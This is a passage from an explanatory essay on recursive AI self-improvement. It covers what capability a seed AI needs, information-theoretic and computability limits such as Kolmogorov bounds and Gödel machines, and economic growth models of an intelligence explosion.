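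In this argument, the first machine must still surpass its makers, but only at designing AI. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute, Yudkowsky's employer, stated a similar condition in 2012. The philosopher Magnus Vinding, in *When Machines Improve Machines*, quotes their claim that a feedback loop may begin once programmers build an AI with "a better-than-human capacity for AI design". When such a machine improves itself, it also improves the intelligence it uses to make further improvements. Muehlhauser and Salamon expect the machine to have a motive, because greater intelligence would help it achieve almost any goal, though a machine that a company assigns to AI research would not need one.

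An AI may not need to match its makers at AI design to start improving itself, because it might still find improvements that they overlooked or never had time to try.

### A designer with no intelligence

Evolution produced intelligence through blind variation and selection, which Chalmers takes as a sign that people can build AI. It also suggests that a self-improving system could in principle start out very stupid, given enough trials and something to select the better results.

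Yudkowsky describes evolution as "the degenerate case of design-and-test where intelligence equals zero". Mutations are random, each test takes an organism's whole life, and nothing reasons about why a design failed. Evolution is especially bad at changes that help only in combination. In his example, an eye needs five genes, each present in 20% of the population. Only one animal in 3,125 will have all five, which is too few for selection to preserve the combination. Evolution can therefore build an eye only if the parts are useful before the eye is complete. A human engineer can plan all five and add them at the same time.

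Chalmers acknowledges the objection that evolution may have needed an enormously complex history or enormous luck. Some of the time evolution took may reflect how slowly animals reproduce. Yudkowsky notes that over the five million years since *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, the front part of the brain grew about sixfold relative to the size expected for a primate. If computing power doubles every 18 months, it grows sixfold in 3.9 years. However, this compares only the size of the hardware, and most of the difficulty may lie in the design.

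The number of trials is a more serious problem. As a rough illustration, five million years is 250,000 generations of 20 years, and a breeding population of 10,000 would give 2.5 billion individuals. A laboratory testing one candidate design per minute on each of 10,000 computers would get through that many in about six months. If each test meant training a model for a week, the search would take almost 5,000 years. This counts only the last stage of evolution, which began with an ape that already had an impressive brain.

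The hardest part of the objection to answer is that evolution may have been lucky. Even if it produced intelligent life on only one planet in a trillion, everyone able to discuss the question would live on such a planet and see that evolution had succeeded there. Our existence is therefore weak evidence that blind search usually works. Crows and octopuses became fairly clever independently of our ancestors, which suggests that at least part of the path to human intelligence was not luck, although no other species has gone on to design computers.

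Evolution is also a doubtful example of recursion, because mutation and selection worked in much the same way throughout, even as brains improved. Yudkowsky mentions a partial exception, that some genetic changes make later useful changes easier, but he doesn't think this substitutes for design by an intelligence. The evolutionary argument therefore supports a low starting threshold where trials take few resources and there is a reliable test. It gives little support for a low acceleration threshold, because the process of designing minds began to improve greatly only after evolution had produced minds that could do the designing themselves.

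### What the first seed AI had to be able to do

Yudkowsky's early plans were for a seed AI somewhere between blind search and a superhuman designer. When he announced *Coding a Transhuman AI* (1998) on a mailing list, he said the futurist philosopher Max More had provoked him to write it by disputing the assumption that human-level AI would lead to AI beyond that level. The half-finished document already had a section on seed AIs, and its other topics included "self-swallowing compilers" and how an AI could represent, notice, understand and invent things.

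Yudkowsky released a second version, *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a*, in May 2000. His announcement, *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a published* (2000), described the document as explaining how to build "a self-improving or 'seed' AI". It defined a seed AI as one that can "understand and rewrite its own source code", which specifies an ability but no level of general intelligence. His strategy document *The Plan to Singularity* added that a better understanding of seed AI might let people develop one with fewer resources than he had thought.

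By 2002 he was more explicit that general intelligence was needed. He thought true recursive self-improvement would come only after the system had significant general intelligence and what he called holonic understanding, a grasp of how the parts of a system work together at every level. Starting from "an unintelligent core" would not let the builders of a seed AI avoid the problem of building a mind.

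Yudkowsky described several stages on the way to the independence threshold. At first, the system applies a fixed list of tricks until it runs out, as a compiler does. Next, it searches for improvements, but each equal gain takes exponentially more computing power. Later, it can see many possible improvements to itself at a time, though most are minor, and only its human programmers can make it intelligent enough to see new kinds. In the last stage he listed, the system's own changes sometimes make it "smarter" in a way that reveals new possibilities. He also described a further, unlisted stage that would meet the threshold, because the improvements available at one level are always enough to reach the next without programmers.

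He also distinguished the ability to invent an algorithm from the ability to invent a better one. An AI that can connect an algorithm to its purpose can, in theory, devise and test a new one, but the result may be worse than what the programmers wrote. Whether the AI improves on their work depends on how skilled the AI and the programmers are at the task and how much effort each puts in. A compiler often beats a human expert at low-level code, even though the expert could do better on any short passage, because the compiler is fast and isn't subject to boredom.

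Yudkowsky thought an AI might surpass people at programming well before it equalled them in general. He compared human programmers to blind painters placing one pixel at a time, because people evolved a sense of sight but no sense for code. An AI could have such a sense, which he called a codic modality, and might then need only "relatively primitive general intelligence" to exceed human programming ability. Language models have since become strong programmers by learning from huge amounts of text and code, without anyone designing a codic modality for them. He was wrong about the method, at least so far, but right that an AI's programming ability could develop ahead of its other abilities.

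In his 2017 reply to Chollet, which MIRI published, Yudkowsky accepted a slightly superhuman seed AI, which sounds more demanding. *Seed AI*, an entry by prhodes, Swimmer963 and colleagues on the AI Alignment Forum's wiki, describes almost the opposite, a program that starts with "minimal intelligence" and reaches the human level after rewriting itself many times. The 2002 account is compatible with both, since a young system could make small improvements long before it was capable enough to start a runaway process. But Yudkowsky didn't draw that distinction in 2017, so these writings give no precise threshold.

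### Proposing, building and selecting

Technical creativity, the inventive part of design skill, involves proposing ideas, building them well enough to try, and selecting the ones worth keeping. Considering these tasks separately makes it easier to see what a machine would need. A system that is poor at one of them can sometimes make up for it with many trials and a good evaluator.

Good, a strong chess player, remarked that much of the imagination in chess can be reduced to routine. A chess program can discover a queen sacrifice that a spectator may find brilliant by trying every legal move, then every reply, for several moves ahead. Chess suits this method unusually well because the rules determine every possible move, and testing one doesn't require building anything. Checkmate settles which side has won, but a program also needs a way to score unfinished games. Deep Blue's programmers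 wrote its scoring rules with help from chess masters, while AlphaZero learned its own by playing itself.

Proposing new designs is the part of AI design that large-scale trial and error can replace most easily, because a blind search can find a design that works without any understanding of why it works. But the number of trials needed grows very fast with the number of parts if the parts are useless separately. For example, a design with five choices, each with ten options of which only one is right, has 100,000 possible combinations. If the design works only when all five choices are right, the system may have to try every combination. If each correct choice improves the score by itself, the system can settle the choices one at a time, in at most 50 trials. Much of what people call insight may consist of seeing that a combination will work before any of its parts has shown a benefit.

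Chalmers makes a related distinction between hill-climbing, which improves a design by small steps, and "hill-leaping", which means spotting a promising design some distance away and going straight to it. A hill-climber can get stuck on a design that every small change makes worse. He thinks this is less likely when there are an enormous number of ways to change a design, as there are with software. But some designs may still be out of reach for a system that can only make small improvements.

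Skill at implementing ideas is harder to replace. If a system thinks of a good training method but makes a mistake in the code, the test will fail and the system may discard the idea. Suppose that one idea in 20 is good. If the system implements 90% of its ideas correctly, a failed test lowers the chance that the idea was good from 5% to about 0.5%. If it implements only 10% correctly, the chance falls only to 4.5%, so the system has learned almost nothing. It can try each idea many times, but a system competent at ordinary engineering would need far fewer attempts.

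Picking out the real improvements becomes harder as the proposals get worse. Out of 1,000 random changes, perhaps one is a real improvement. A test that wrongly passes 1% of the useless ones will pass about ten of them, so about ten of the eleven changes that pass will be useless. Repeating the test helps if its mistakes are random, but not if the same flaw lets the useless changes through every time. A system that relies on testing many poor ideas therefore needs a more accurate test than a researcher with good ideas does.

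Researchers also have to select ideas before testing them. A laboratory with enough computing power for only three large training runs cannot try 1,000 ideas and keep the best. It has to choose three, often based on smaller experiments that may not predict results at scale. Modest creativity may be enough when tests are accurate and need little computing, as when an AI tries to make a piece of code run faster, but when tests take weeks of computing, the system needs good research judgement or people who will supply it.

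### Does designing AI take general intelligence?

Besides programming, AI researchers read papers, do mathematics, diagnose strange results, estimate costs, and decide what a new system should be able to do. A machine that could do all of this well would have many of the abilities people call general intelligence, so "skill at designing AI" may be no narrower a requirement than general intelligence.

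Yudkowsky's 2002 paper supports this objection. He suspected that specialised AI couldn't match human performance even in most single fields, because people bring so many different abilities to each one. Deep Blue beat Kasparov with a method unlike the human one, but that method was of no use outside chess. He also thought that a mind's abilities are uneven, and that unusual strength in learning or self-improvement tends to raise the others. If so, a machine that began as a specialist in AI design might soon develop broader abilities.

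One reply is that an AI can make an improvement without having every skill in the field. An AI that speeds up a training program by 3% has made a real improvement even if it can't read a research paper, since people can do the rest. This argument is persuasive for the starting threshold but fails for the independence threshold, because the system must then do the rest itself, and its weakest necessary skill may determine how far it gets.

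But even if the objection is right, it shows only that the first system must be general, not that it must be smarter than its makers. Most AI researchers are generally intelligent and improve AI without being smarter than the field that trained them. A machine with broad but mediocre abilities and a strength in AI design could meet all the objection's requirements.

### Dependence on the whole economy

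Vinding disputes that a machine's skill at designing machines would change very much. People already use the latest technology to build the next generation, and computers have long done calculations that no unaided engineer could. "Superhuman" abilities have therefore been part of the process for decades, and they have led to continued growth rather than an explosion.

The software engineer Ramez Naam gives the example of Intel, which uses its computers to design better chips. Those chips make its computers faster and allow more sophisticated design work on the next chips. If self-improvement means using better tools to make better tools, Intel has been improving itself for a long time. Naam observes that the percentage growth of Intel and Google slowed as they got larger, because other forces hold back growth even when there is a feedback loop.

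Vinding argues that even if software engineers are the main bottleneck in AI, a million times as many of them would soon run into other bottlenecks, such as chip production and energy. Relieving those would mean advancing the whole economy, so the question becomes whether the economy can grow explosively. He accepts that its growth rate has jumped in the past, but thinks recent trends in growth and hardware are reasons to doubt explosive growth now. He also rejects the idea of a single threshold on a scale of intelligence. A country's GDP is also an informative number, he says, but we don't expect it to start growing explosively when it reaches a certain value.

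Intel's loop differs from the one Muehlhauser and Salamon describe, because faster chips gave the engineers better tools but left their intelligence about the same. In Yudkowsky's terms, this is weak rather than strong self-improvement. If engineers' thinking takes up half the time needed to design a chip, infinitely fast computers can only halve the total. An AI that also does the thinking could remove that limit, but it would then face the limits Vinding has in mind, because a better chip design is worth little without a factory to make the chip.

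How soon a self-improving AI would be limited by electricity and factories depends on what it is trying to improve, since a better chip has to be manufactured but better software can run on hardware that a company already owns. Vinding's objection is therefore much stronger against a long intelligence explosion than against its first steps. It also applies equally to a machine smarter than its makers, which would still need electricity and factories.

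### Insights or accumulated knowledge

Hanson doubts that AI has a few deep design secrets for a clever machine to find. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, quotes Hanson's description of the scenario he rejects, in which a small team with tiny resources finds "a big innovation in AI software architecture", applies it to its AI, and then pulls ahead very quickly. If no such innovation exists, a machine with a special talent for AI architecture has little to use that talent on.

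In a 2008 exchange collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), Hanson argued that capable minds depend mostly on a large stock of knowledge and skills. He had some sympathy with Douglas Lenat, an AI researcher whose Cyc project employed people to enter everyday facts into a computer by hand. Lenat had concluded that architecture was overrated and that programs learned slowly mainly because they knew so little. On this view, a machine that redesigned its own reasoning would still have to acquire that knowledge, which takes time and comes mostly from the rest of the world.

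Yudkowsky saw little value in knowledge that people typed into a program. He had written in 2002 that a program with a symbol named "hamburger" knows nothing about hamburgers, and at most recognises the word. In the debate he pointed to chimpanzees, whose brains are mostly similar to ours. No amount of human culture turns a chimpanzee into an engineer, so a fairly small difference in brain design seems to determine how much knowledge a mind can acquire and use.

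Language models provide some evidence for both views. Their basic learning method takes little code, while their abilities depend heavily on the vast amount of text they learn from, which fits Hanson's emphasis on content. But a general learning method extracted the facts from that text, whereas Lenat's staff entered them by hand, and improvements to the method let later models learn more from the same text. An AI that finds such an improvement doesn't have to collect the world's knowledge again, although it may have to pay for another training run.

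Hanson also questioned whether tools that improve one another give their owner a decisive lead. He imagined a company called UberTool that makes such tools and keeps the improvements to itself, and he compared it with the work of Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse. Engelbart wanted his laboratory to use its inventions to get better at inventing. The laboratory greatly influenced computing but did not pull far ahead of the rest of the industry. Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about why. Yudkowsky argued that Engelbart's loop was not recursive enough, because a mouse and a better screen add only a little to an engineer's thinking.

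If Hanson is right that progress consists of many small additions, a system needs less creativity to start improving itself. A thousand improvements of 0.5% would multiply performance by almost 150, and a system of ordinary ability could find a few of them. Finding ten would improve its performance by about 5%. It would be much less likely to get far ahead, because other systems and people would be finding the rest.

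## Mathematical results on programs that build better programs

The arguments so far assume that a system can build something more capable than itself. If a theorem ruled this out, the first system's intelligence would not matter. Yampolskiy gives a short proof that seems to rule it out. Suppose a program cannot solve some problem X, but rewrites itself and then solves it. The rewriting was part of how the program solved X, so the original program could solve X all along, which contradicts the assumption.

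This reasoning is flawed because it counts anything a program will eventually do as something it "can" do already. By the same logic, anyone who could learn calculus in a year can already do calculus. The proof shows that whatever a closed program eventually does follows from its starting code, but people who talk about self-improvement care about what a system can do now, or by next week. Yudkowsky dismisses the same reasoning in his essay *Complexity and Intelligence*, comparing it to the claim that Einstein's mother must have been a great physicist.

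### Von Neumann's critical size

In the late 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann asked how a machine could build another as complex as itself. Factories make things simpler than themselves, but living things have offspring that are as complex as they are and, over many generations, more complex. He proposed a "critical size" below which machines can build only simpler machines. Above that size, they can build machines as complex as themselves or more complex, and the process, "if properly arranged, can become explosive" (quoted in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026).

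Von Neumann imagined a machine that floats among loose parts and carries a coded description of itself on a tape. Its constructor can build whatever a tape describes, and its copier duplicates tapes without interpreting them. A controller first has the copier duplicate the tape, then has the constructor build a new machine from the description, and finally attaches the duplicate tape to the new machine. The new machine can then repeat the process.

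In this design, the tape describes only the machine, and the copier supplies the new machine's tape. This answers the objection that a machine cannot contain a full plan of itself because the plan would have to include a plan of the plan, and so on forever.

The design also allows for evolution. If the machine has an extra part and the tape describes it, the offspring inherit that part. A random error in the description of the extra part passes to later generations and may occasionally be useful. An error in the description of the constructor, copier or controller usually leaves the offspring unable to reproduce.

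Von Neumann showed that a machine can build its equal, or something more complex if it has the right description. He did not show where a better description would come from, other than chance. The critical size was a conjecture. He gave no figure for it and had no exact definition of the "complication" it was supposed to measure, which he described as "the potentiality to do things".

His threshold also has little to do with intelligence. Bacteria reproduce, and any program that can copy files can duplicate an AI. A system passes the threshold if it can build from a design, but a self-improving AI has to come up with a better design.

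### Can a program add to its own information?

A more precise argument uses algorithmic information, also called Kolmogorov complexity. The algorithmic information in an object $x$, written $K(x)$, is the length of the shortest program that outputs $x$ and then stops. A million digits that alternate between 0 and 1 contain very little, because a one-line program can print them. A million coin flips almost always contain about a million bits, because the shortest way to specify them is to list them.

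Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, state the rule that seems to limit self-improvement:

$$K(f(x)) \le K(x) + K(f) + c$$

Here $f$ is any deterministic procedure and $c$ is a constant that does not depend on $x$. The rule holds because the shortest program for $x$, followed by $f$, is a program for $f(x)$. If $x$ is an AI and $f$ is the procedure that turns it into its successor, the successor can contain at most slightly more algorithmic information than the AI and the procedure combined.

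Repeating the process hardly helps, because anyone who has the first program can specify its $n$th successor by giving the number $n$, which takes about $\log_2 n$ bits. A million generations therefore add about 20 bits, plus a small overhead. Matt Mahoney, who announced a "(rather trivial)" self-improving program in the 2008 mailing-list thread *A model of RSI*, proved a bound of this kind. Yampolskiy takes it to mean that such a program could gain very little knowledge in practice.

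But a more capable system doesn't have to contain more algorithmic information, so the bound doesn't limit capability. Filling a program's memory with random noise gives it as much algorithmic information as that memory can hold, but doesn't make the program more capable. A comment on the forum post *contra anton on kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* gives the example of two programs that predict the path of a ball thrown on the Moon. One stores a hundred measured positions and draws straight lines between them. The other uses the formula for a parabola, which makes it shorter and more accurate.

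Yudkowsky answers a subtler version of the argument, which uses the halting problem to suggest that a program must become more complex to become more powerful. The halting problem is to determine whether a given program will ever stop. No program can solve it for all programs, and a solver can be right about every program up to a certain size only if that size is at most slightly greater than the solver's own complexity. But this theorem gives only an upper limit, and Yudkowsky would be astonished if a machine with 500 internal states could solve the problem for every machine with 50. A system far below its limit could improve a lot without becoming more complex.

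Algorithmic information also ignores running time. The forum discussion compares AlphaZero after one game of self-play with AlphaZero after $10^{20}$ games. The two have almost the same algorithmic information because their source code differs only in the number of games to play, but only the second is useful to someone who wants a strong opponent today. An AI that finds a faster way to do the same calculations improves in the same sense.

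Finzi and colleagues propose a measure that takes limited computing into account. Epiplexity is the amount of structure that an observer can learn from data $X$ within a time limit $T$. Among all the predictive programs $P$ that run within the limit, choose the one that minimises

$$|P| + \mathbb{E}[\log_2 1/P(X)]$$

The first term is the length of the program, and the second is the expected number of bits needed to record what the program fails to predict. The epiplexity is the length of the chosen program. Pure noise has almost no epiplexity, because no program predicts it better than guessing.

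They tested the idea on cellular automata, rows of cells that a simple rule updates step by step. They trained language models to predict the state of a 64-cell row after 48 steps. Under one rule, the models quickly learned all there was to learn. Under another, the models made no progress because the results looked random. Under a third, the models kept learning as training continued. The three rules are about equally short, so a short program can produce a lot of learnable structure or none. That structure may still be useless for any particular task, including AI design.

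### What has to come from outside

The information argument is correct on one point, which is that no program can deduce facts that its code and data do not imply. In an example from the forum discussion, if someone flips a coin and hides the result, building a more intelligent successor will not reveal it. But this limit applies to closed systems, and an AI that reads new data or runs experiments is not one.

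*Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* (2026) proves that a fixed, closed system cannot by itself produce a history in which every step adds information that cannot be compressed into the earlier history. The system could get such information from other agents. The theorem still allows a short program to produce endless complexity. Its conclusion is close to its assumption, because the history it describes requires steps that a closed system cannot supply. AlphaZero became superhuman at its games without any such steps, because the rules already determined which moves were good.

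Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, point out that if a language model is trained only to reproduce its predecessor's output, perfect training yields the same model. Imperfect training changes the model, but there is no reason to expect the change to be an improvement. Improvement requires a check against something other than the model itself, such as a measurement, a proof checker or a test of whether code runs. They describe this claim as narrower than a universal impossibility theorem.

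Zenil and colleagues distinguish a system that needs no human labour from one that is cut off from the world. An AI that read instruments and ran its own experiments could pass the independence threshold and still be constantly corrected by what it observed.

The correction can also become rarer over time. In their simplest model, a share $\alpha_s$ of the training distribution in round $s$ comes from outside, and the fraction of the initial error left after $t$ rounds is

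$$\prod_{s=1}^{t}(1-\alpha_s)$$

If the share of data from outside falls from 1/2 to 1/3, 1/4 and so on, 1% of the error is left after 99 rounds, when 1% of the data comes from outside. If the share halves every round instead, about 29% of the error never disappears. An AI may therefore need a smaller share of outside data each round, but if the share falls too quickly, some of the error will remain.

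### A machine that rewrites itself only after a proof

*Gödel Machines* (2003), by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, describes a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile. It starts with a problem solver, which can be any ordinary learning algorithm, and a proof searcher. The searcher looks for proofs using axioms that describe the hardware, the program's starting code, what is known about the environment, and a utility function, which is typically the machine's expected total reward over the rest of its lifetime.

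The searcher runs many small programs that write proofs and propose rewrites. The machine carries out a rewrite only when the searcher has proved that

$$u(\text{rewrite now}) > u(\text{keep searching})$$

where $u$ is the expected utility. The right-hand side includes the value of any better rewrite that the machine might find later. Suppose the machine expects a reward of 100 with its present code and 120 after a certain rewrite. If another hour of searching would almost certainly turn up a rewrite worth 150, the machine should not accept the first one, and a consistent set of axioms will not let it prove that it should.

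Schmidhuber proves that, if the axioms are consistent, every rewrite the machine makes has a higher expected utility than waiting for an alternative. The process is recursive in the strict sense because a rewrite can also replace the proof searcher, and the proof must account for how this affects later rewrites.

The guarantee covers only what the machine can prove. Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine will miss some good rewrites even with unlimited computing power. By Rice's theorem, no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether the program has a given non-trivial behaviour. The machine can still prove that a particular change is good. For example, it might easily prove that doubling the speed of a subroutine will save more time than making the change will take.

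The machine in this design doesn't have to start at the human level. Schmidhuber calls the initial solver "typically sub-optimal", and the searcher tries proof-writing programs systematically, without any insight into which will work. The search therefore needs an enormous amount of computation, and people have to supply the axioms, which takes a good deal of intelligence.

The searcher gives more time to shorter proof-writing programs. If there are ten possible instructions, a particular program of 20 instructions gets one part in $10^{20}$ of the time. Even if that program needs a microsecond to write its proof, the search could take about three million years to find the proof. The search is still "optimal" in theory, because the factor of $10^{20}$ does not grow as the problems get harder. Schmidhuber notes that earlier methods with fixed searchers typically had slowdowns of far more than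 $10^{1000}$. A Gödel machine could rewrite its searcher to remove such a slowdown, but it would have to use the slow searcher to find the first useful proof.

A better theorem prover would shorten the search, but researchers would still have no axioms from which to prove that a certain change to a training method will produce a better language model. Instead, they train the model and measure the result. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a later coding agent, also replaces proof with testing. This makes self-improvement practical but gives up the guarantee, because a change that passes the tests may still make the agent worse at something the tests do not cover.

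### Is unlimited self-improvement a fallacy?

Hall examined the charge that unlimited self-improvement is a "bootstrap fallacy". The charge is based mainly on experience. The founders of AI listed self-improvement among their research topics in the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, but for the next half-century every learning program stopped improving at a disappointingly low level. The best-known examples are Douglas Lenat's AM and Eurisko, which seemed to work well at first and then stalled.

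Critics could also point out that chimpanzees learn but will never build even a chimp-level AI, however long they work on it. They could further argue that every learner needs an inductive bias, a tendency to favour some explanations over others. A stronger bias makes learning faster but restricts what the learner can discover, so a learner fast enough to be useful may always be too narrow to improve without limit.

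Hall asks whether there is a level of ability, which he calls universality, at which a program can improve itself without limit. One reason to think there is comes from Solomonoff induction, a mathematical method of prediction that would find any regularity in a sequence of symbols. No computer can carry it out exactly, but nothing seems to prevent ever closer approximations, so Hall thinks no theorem could show that learning must stop at a fixed level. Another reason is that evolution continued past single-celled life, although a blind search might have been expected to stall there, much as Lenat's programs stalled.

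Hall finds the scientific community the most convincing example of universality. Individual scientists forget things, grow old and get stuck in their ways, but the community keeps learning because other people approach the same problems with different biases. If people can build one machine with human-level intelligence, Hall argues, they can build a community of them. He concludes that universality is possible and that at least one example of it exists.

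The example of science suggests that improvement can continue for a very long time without any member of the group being smarter than a human scientist. But a few centuries of progress cannot show that there is no limit, and science is not a closed system, because it depends on experiments. Hall thinks the average person may fall just short of universality, because research takes an IQ of about 140. He therefore expects that AIs will have to reach the level of research scientists, which is close to that of their makers, and form a community before unlimited feedback can begin.

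Hall expected this to make any takeoff slower than people had imagined. One of his reasons was that the first human-level AIs would be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers". That reason is now much weaker, because language models became good at programming early. His other reasons included the time a scientific community needs to develop a theory and the time engineers need to put it into practice.

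### A threshold of self-knowledge

In July 2026, Zhang and colleagues revived von Neumann's idea, applying it to introspection instead of reproduction. They define introspection as a system's ability to simulate its own workings accurately enough to find and correct its faults. They conjecture that AI systems below some level of this ability will accumulate errors or stop improving, while systems above that level can keep making real gains.

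Their mathematics starts from Kleene's second recursion theorem, which implies that a program can make use of its own complete source code. The simplest example is a quine, a program of a few lines that prints its own text. It works much like von Neumann's machine, by using a stored description twice. Zhang and colleagues use the theorem to construct a program $\omega$ that satisfies

$$\varphi_\omega \simeq \varphi_{M(V(f_T(\omega)))}$$

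where $\varphi_e$ is the function that program $e$ computes. The simulator $f_T$ runs the program's own code for at most $T$ steps, the evaluator $V$ judges the result, and $M$ writes a modified version.

They prove that such a program can eventually turn itself into any other program. The proof lets it try every possible text in order, with an evaluator that accepts everything, so it shows that the system can eventually reach a better program, but not that it would recognise one or get there in a reasonable time. They also use Rice's theorem to prove that no evaluator can decide in every case whether a successor is an improvement. Finally, they prove that a program that uses proof search to choose its changes is equivalent to a Gödel machine and has the same guarantee.

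Under the theorem that comes closest to establishing a threshold, a system able to make any chosen change to itself must contain a description of itself and a means of reading it. The theorem applies to a finite system that works out its own changes and is not given its own code. The last condition excludes the most likely case, since an AI company can give its AI access to the model's weights and training code. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that such a system would not need the internal description, but they do not count it as autonomous.

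An AI could also make a better successor by editing only the training code, as people do. Having the required structure is little evidence of intelligence, since even a quine, a program that prints its own source code, contains a description of itself.

Zhang and colleagues reviewed studies of language models, without running experiments of their own, and concluded that current models have only "quasi-introspection", a partial and unreliable knowledge of themselves. Among the studies they cite, Binder and colleagues found that a model could predict its own behaviour better than a second model trained to predict it, but Song and colleagues tested 21 models and found no such advantage. Neither result shows how much self-knowledge a system needs to improve its successor.

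Zhang and colleagues leave open whether their threshold is sharp or gradual, and only observation can settle that. Only observation can show how much computing and outside data a real system needs to find each improvement, and how often its tests accept a useless change as a good one. Computability theory covers what a program can do in unlimited time, so it does not distinguish a search that takes an hour from one that takes three million years. In practice, that difference determines whether an AI can start improving itself at all.

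## Growth models of self-improvement

How fast a self-improving system progresses depends on how much work each improvement takes and how much it helps with the next one. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) calls this the return on cognitive reinvestment and introduces it with the first man-made nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. Each uranium atom that splits releases neutrons, which can split further atoms. Whether the reaction grows depends on the multiplication factor, the average number of new neutrons that one neutron leads to. A reaction with a factor below 1 dies out however many neutrons start it, while one with a factor above 1 grows even from a small start. Fermi's reactor had a factor of 1.0006, and its neutron count doubled every two minutes until the team shut it down.

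In growth models of AI, progress speeds up if each increase in research ability produces enough further progress. The models don't tie the speedup to a particular level of intelligence, so an AI's progress could speed up while it is no more intelligent than its makers, or slow down even when it is far more intelligent than they are.

### The growth equation

Let $A$ be a measure of an AI's capability and $\dot{A}$ the rate at which it rises. Many of these models come down to

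$$\dot{A} = cA^r$$

where $c$ sets the overall pace and $r$ describes the returns to research. If $r$ is exactly 1, a system that is twice as capable progresses twice as fast, so its capability doubles at regular intervals, like savings at a fixed rate of interest. If $r$ is between 0 and 1, the amount gained each year still rises, but each doubling takes longer than the one before. If $r$ is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, which is what these models usually mean by acceleration.

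Above 1, each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the previous one took, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period and capability reaches infinity in the model on a definite date. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026) calls this singular growth and isn't sure that anyone in the field expects it. Ord takes the infinite value as a sign that something the model leaves out must take over before that date. The equation could still describe a large part of the growth, just as an exponential curve describes a growing population well until food or space runs short.

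A system's starting capability affects how quickly it improves, but not whether its improvement speeds up or slows down. If $r$ is 1.3, a system a hundred times as capable as another doubles its capability about four times as quickly, and both accelerate. If $r$ is 0.7, the more capable system takes about four times as long to double, because it has already used up the easier improvements, and both slow down. This assumes that $r$ stays constant. If returns to research rose as AI became more capable, acceleration could depend on reaching a certain level of capability.

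### Why matching the makers may be enough

The values of $r$ in this debate mostly come from a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

$$\dot{A} = \delta L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

Here $L$ is research labour and $\delta$ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent $\lambda$ describes how much progress speeds up when more researchers work at the same time, and is at most 1 because researchers duplicate each other's work and spend time coordinating. The exponent $\beta$ describes how quickly new ideas get harder to find as the field advances.

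With a fixed number of researchers and $\beta$ above zero, the percentage growth rate falls as $A$ rises. Fields such as chip design kept up their growth by hiring more and more people. An AI company could instead run more copies of its AI. Let $A$ stand for the efficiency of the AI's software, meaning how much research it can do on a given set of chips, and let $C$ stand for the chips. The total labour is then $L = CA$, and putting this into Jones's equation gives

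$$\dot{A} = \delta (CA)^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta} = cA^{1+\lambda-\beta}$$

where $c$ stands for $\delta C^{\lambda}$. If the stock of chips stays fixed, $c$ is constant, and this is the growth equation with $r = 1 + \lambda - \beta$. Progress therefore accelerates if $\lambda$ is greater than $\beta$, that is, if the extra researchers more than make up for the increasing difficulty of the research.

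Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.8 and $\beta$ is 0.5, so $r$ is 1.3. When efficiency doubles, the company can run twice as many researchers, which raises the growth rate by 74%. But ideas also become harder to find, which cuts the rate by 29%. Together, these effects raise the rate by about 23%. If the first doubling takes a year, the tenth takes less than two months, and efficiency rises a thousandfold in 4.7 years.

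If $\beta$ is instead 1.1, $r$ is 0.7. Doubling the number of researchers still raises the growth rate by 74%, but the greater difficulty cuts it by 53%, so it falls by about 19% overall. The tenth doubling takes six and a half years, and a thousandfold gain takes about 30 years. The AI is equally intelligent in both examples, and in both it does all the research and keeps improving, but its improvement accelerates only in the first.

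Davidson, Halperin and colleagues build a model of this kind in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026). As Ord describes it, the AI in the model does research as well as a person. It doesn't need ideas that its makers could not have had. If a laboratory's chips run 1,000 AI researchers, each as good as a human one, and those researchers double the software's efficiency, the same chips can run 2,000. In this economic form of the parity argument, AI that starts level with its makers gets ahead of them as the number of AI researchers grows, whereas Chalmers's proof needed a machine that was already ahead.

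Davidson and colleagues also connect research in different sectors, so that better software speeds up chip research and better chips speed up software research. In a second feedback loop, higher economic output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together overcome diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating 5% of the work in other sectors produces a singularity within six years.

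Ray Solomonoff, the computer scientist whose induction method Hall relied on, made a similar argument in 1985. Computing speed was doubling about every two years. Solomonoff reasoned that if AI took over the research behind this trend, each doubling would also make the AI work twice as fast, halving the time to the next doubling. The doublings would take two years, then one year, then six months, and so on, and computing speed would become infinite after four years.

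Solomonoff's series corresponds to $r = 2$, or $\lambda = 1$ and $\beta = 0$ in Jones's terms. It therefore assumes that extra research speed is never wasted and that ideas never get harder to find. Ord objects that keeping up the trend in chips has taken more and more labour and capital, and that new chips take time to make. The modern models replace Solomonoff's two assumptions with numbers that researchers can try to measure.

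All these models describe an explosion in the amount of research labour. Ord calls this a "labour explosion" and points out that nobody has yet modelled an explosion in intelligence itself. An AI that could make more copies of itself could presumably also work on making itself smarter, so he regards the labour models as something of a lower bound. But the argument depends on the first AI being good enough for more copies of it to be useful. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, remark that infinite copies of GPT-2, a 2019 language model that could barely keep to a topic, would arguably have little effect on the world.

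### When people still do part of the work

The equation $L = CA$ assumes that AI does all the research, so a system has to pass the independence threshold before the model applies to it. Before then, the work left to people limits how much the AI can speed things up. If AI takes over a fraction $f$ of the work and does it instantly, the most it can speed up research is

$$\frac{1}{1-f}$$

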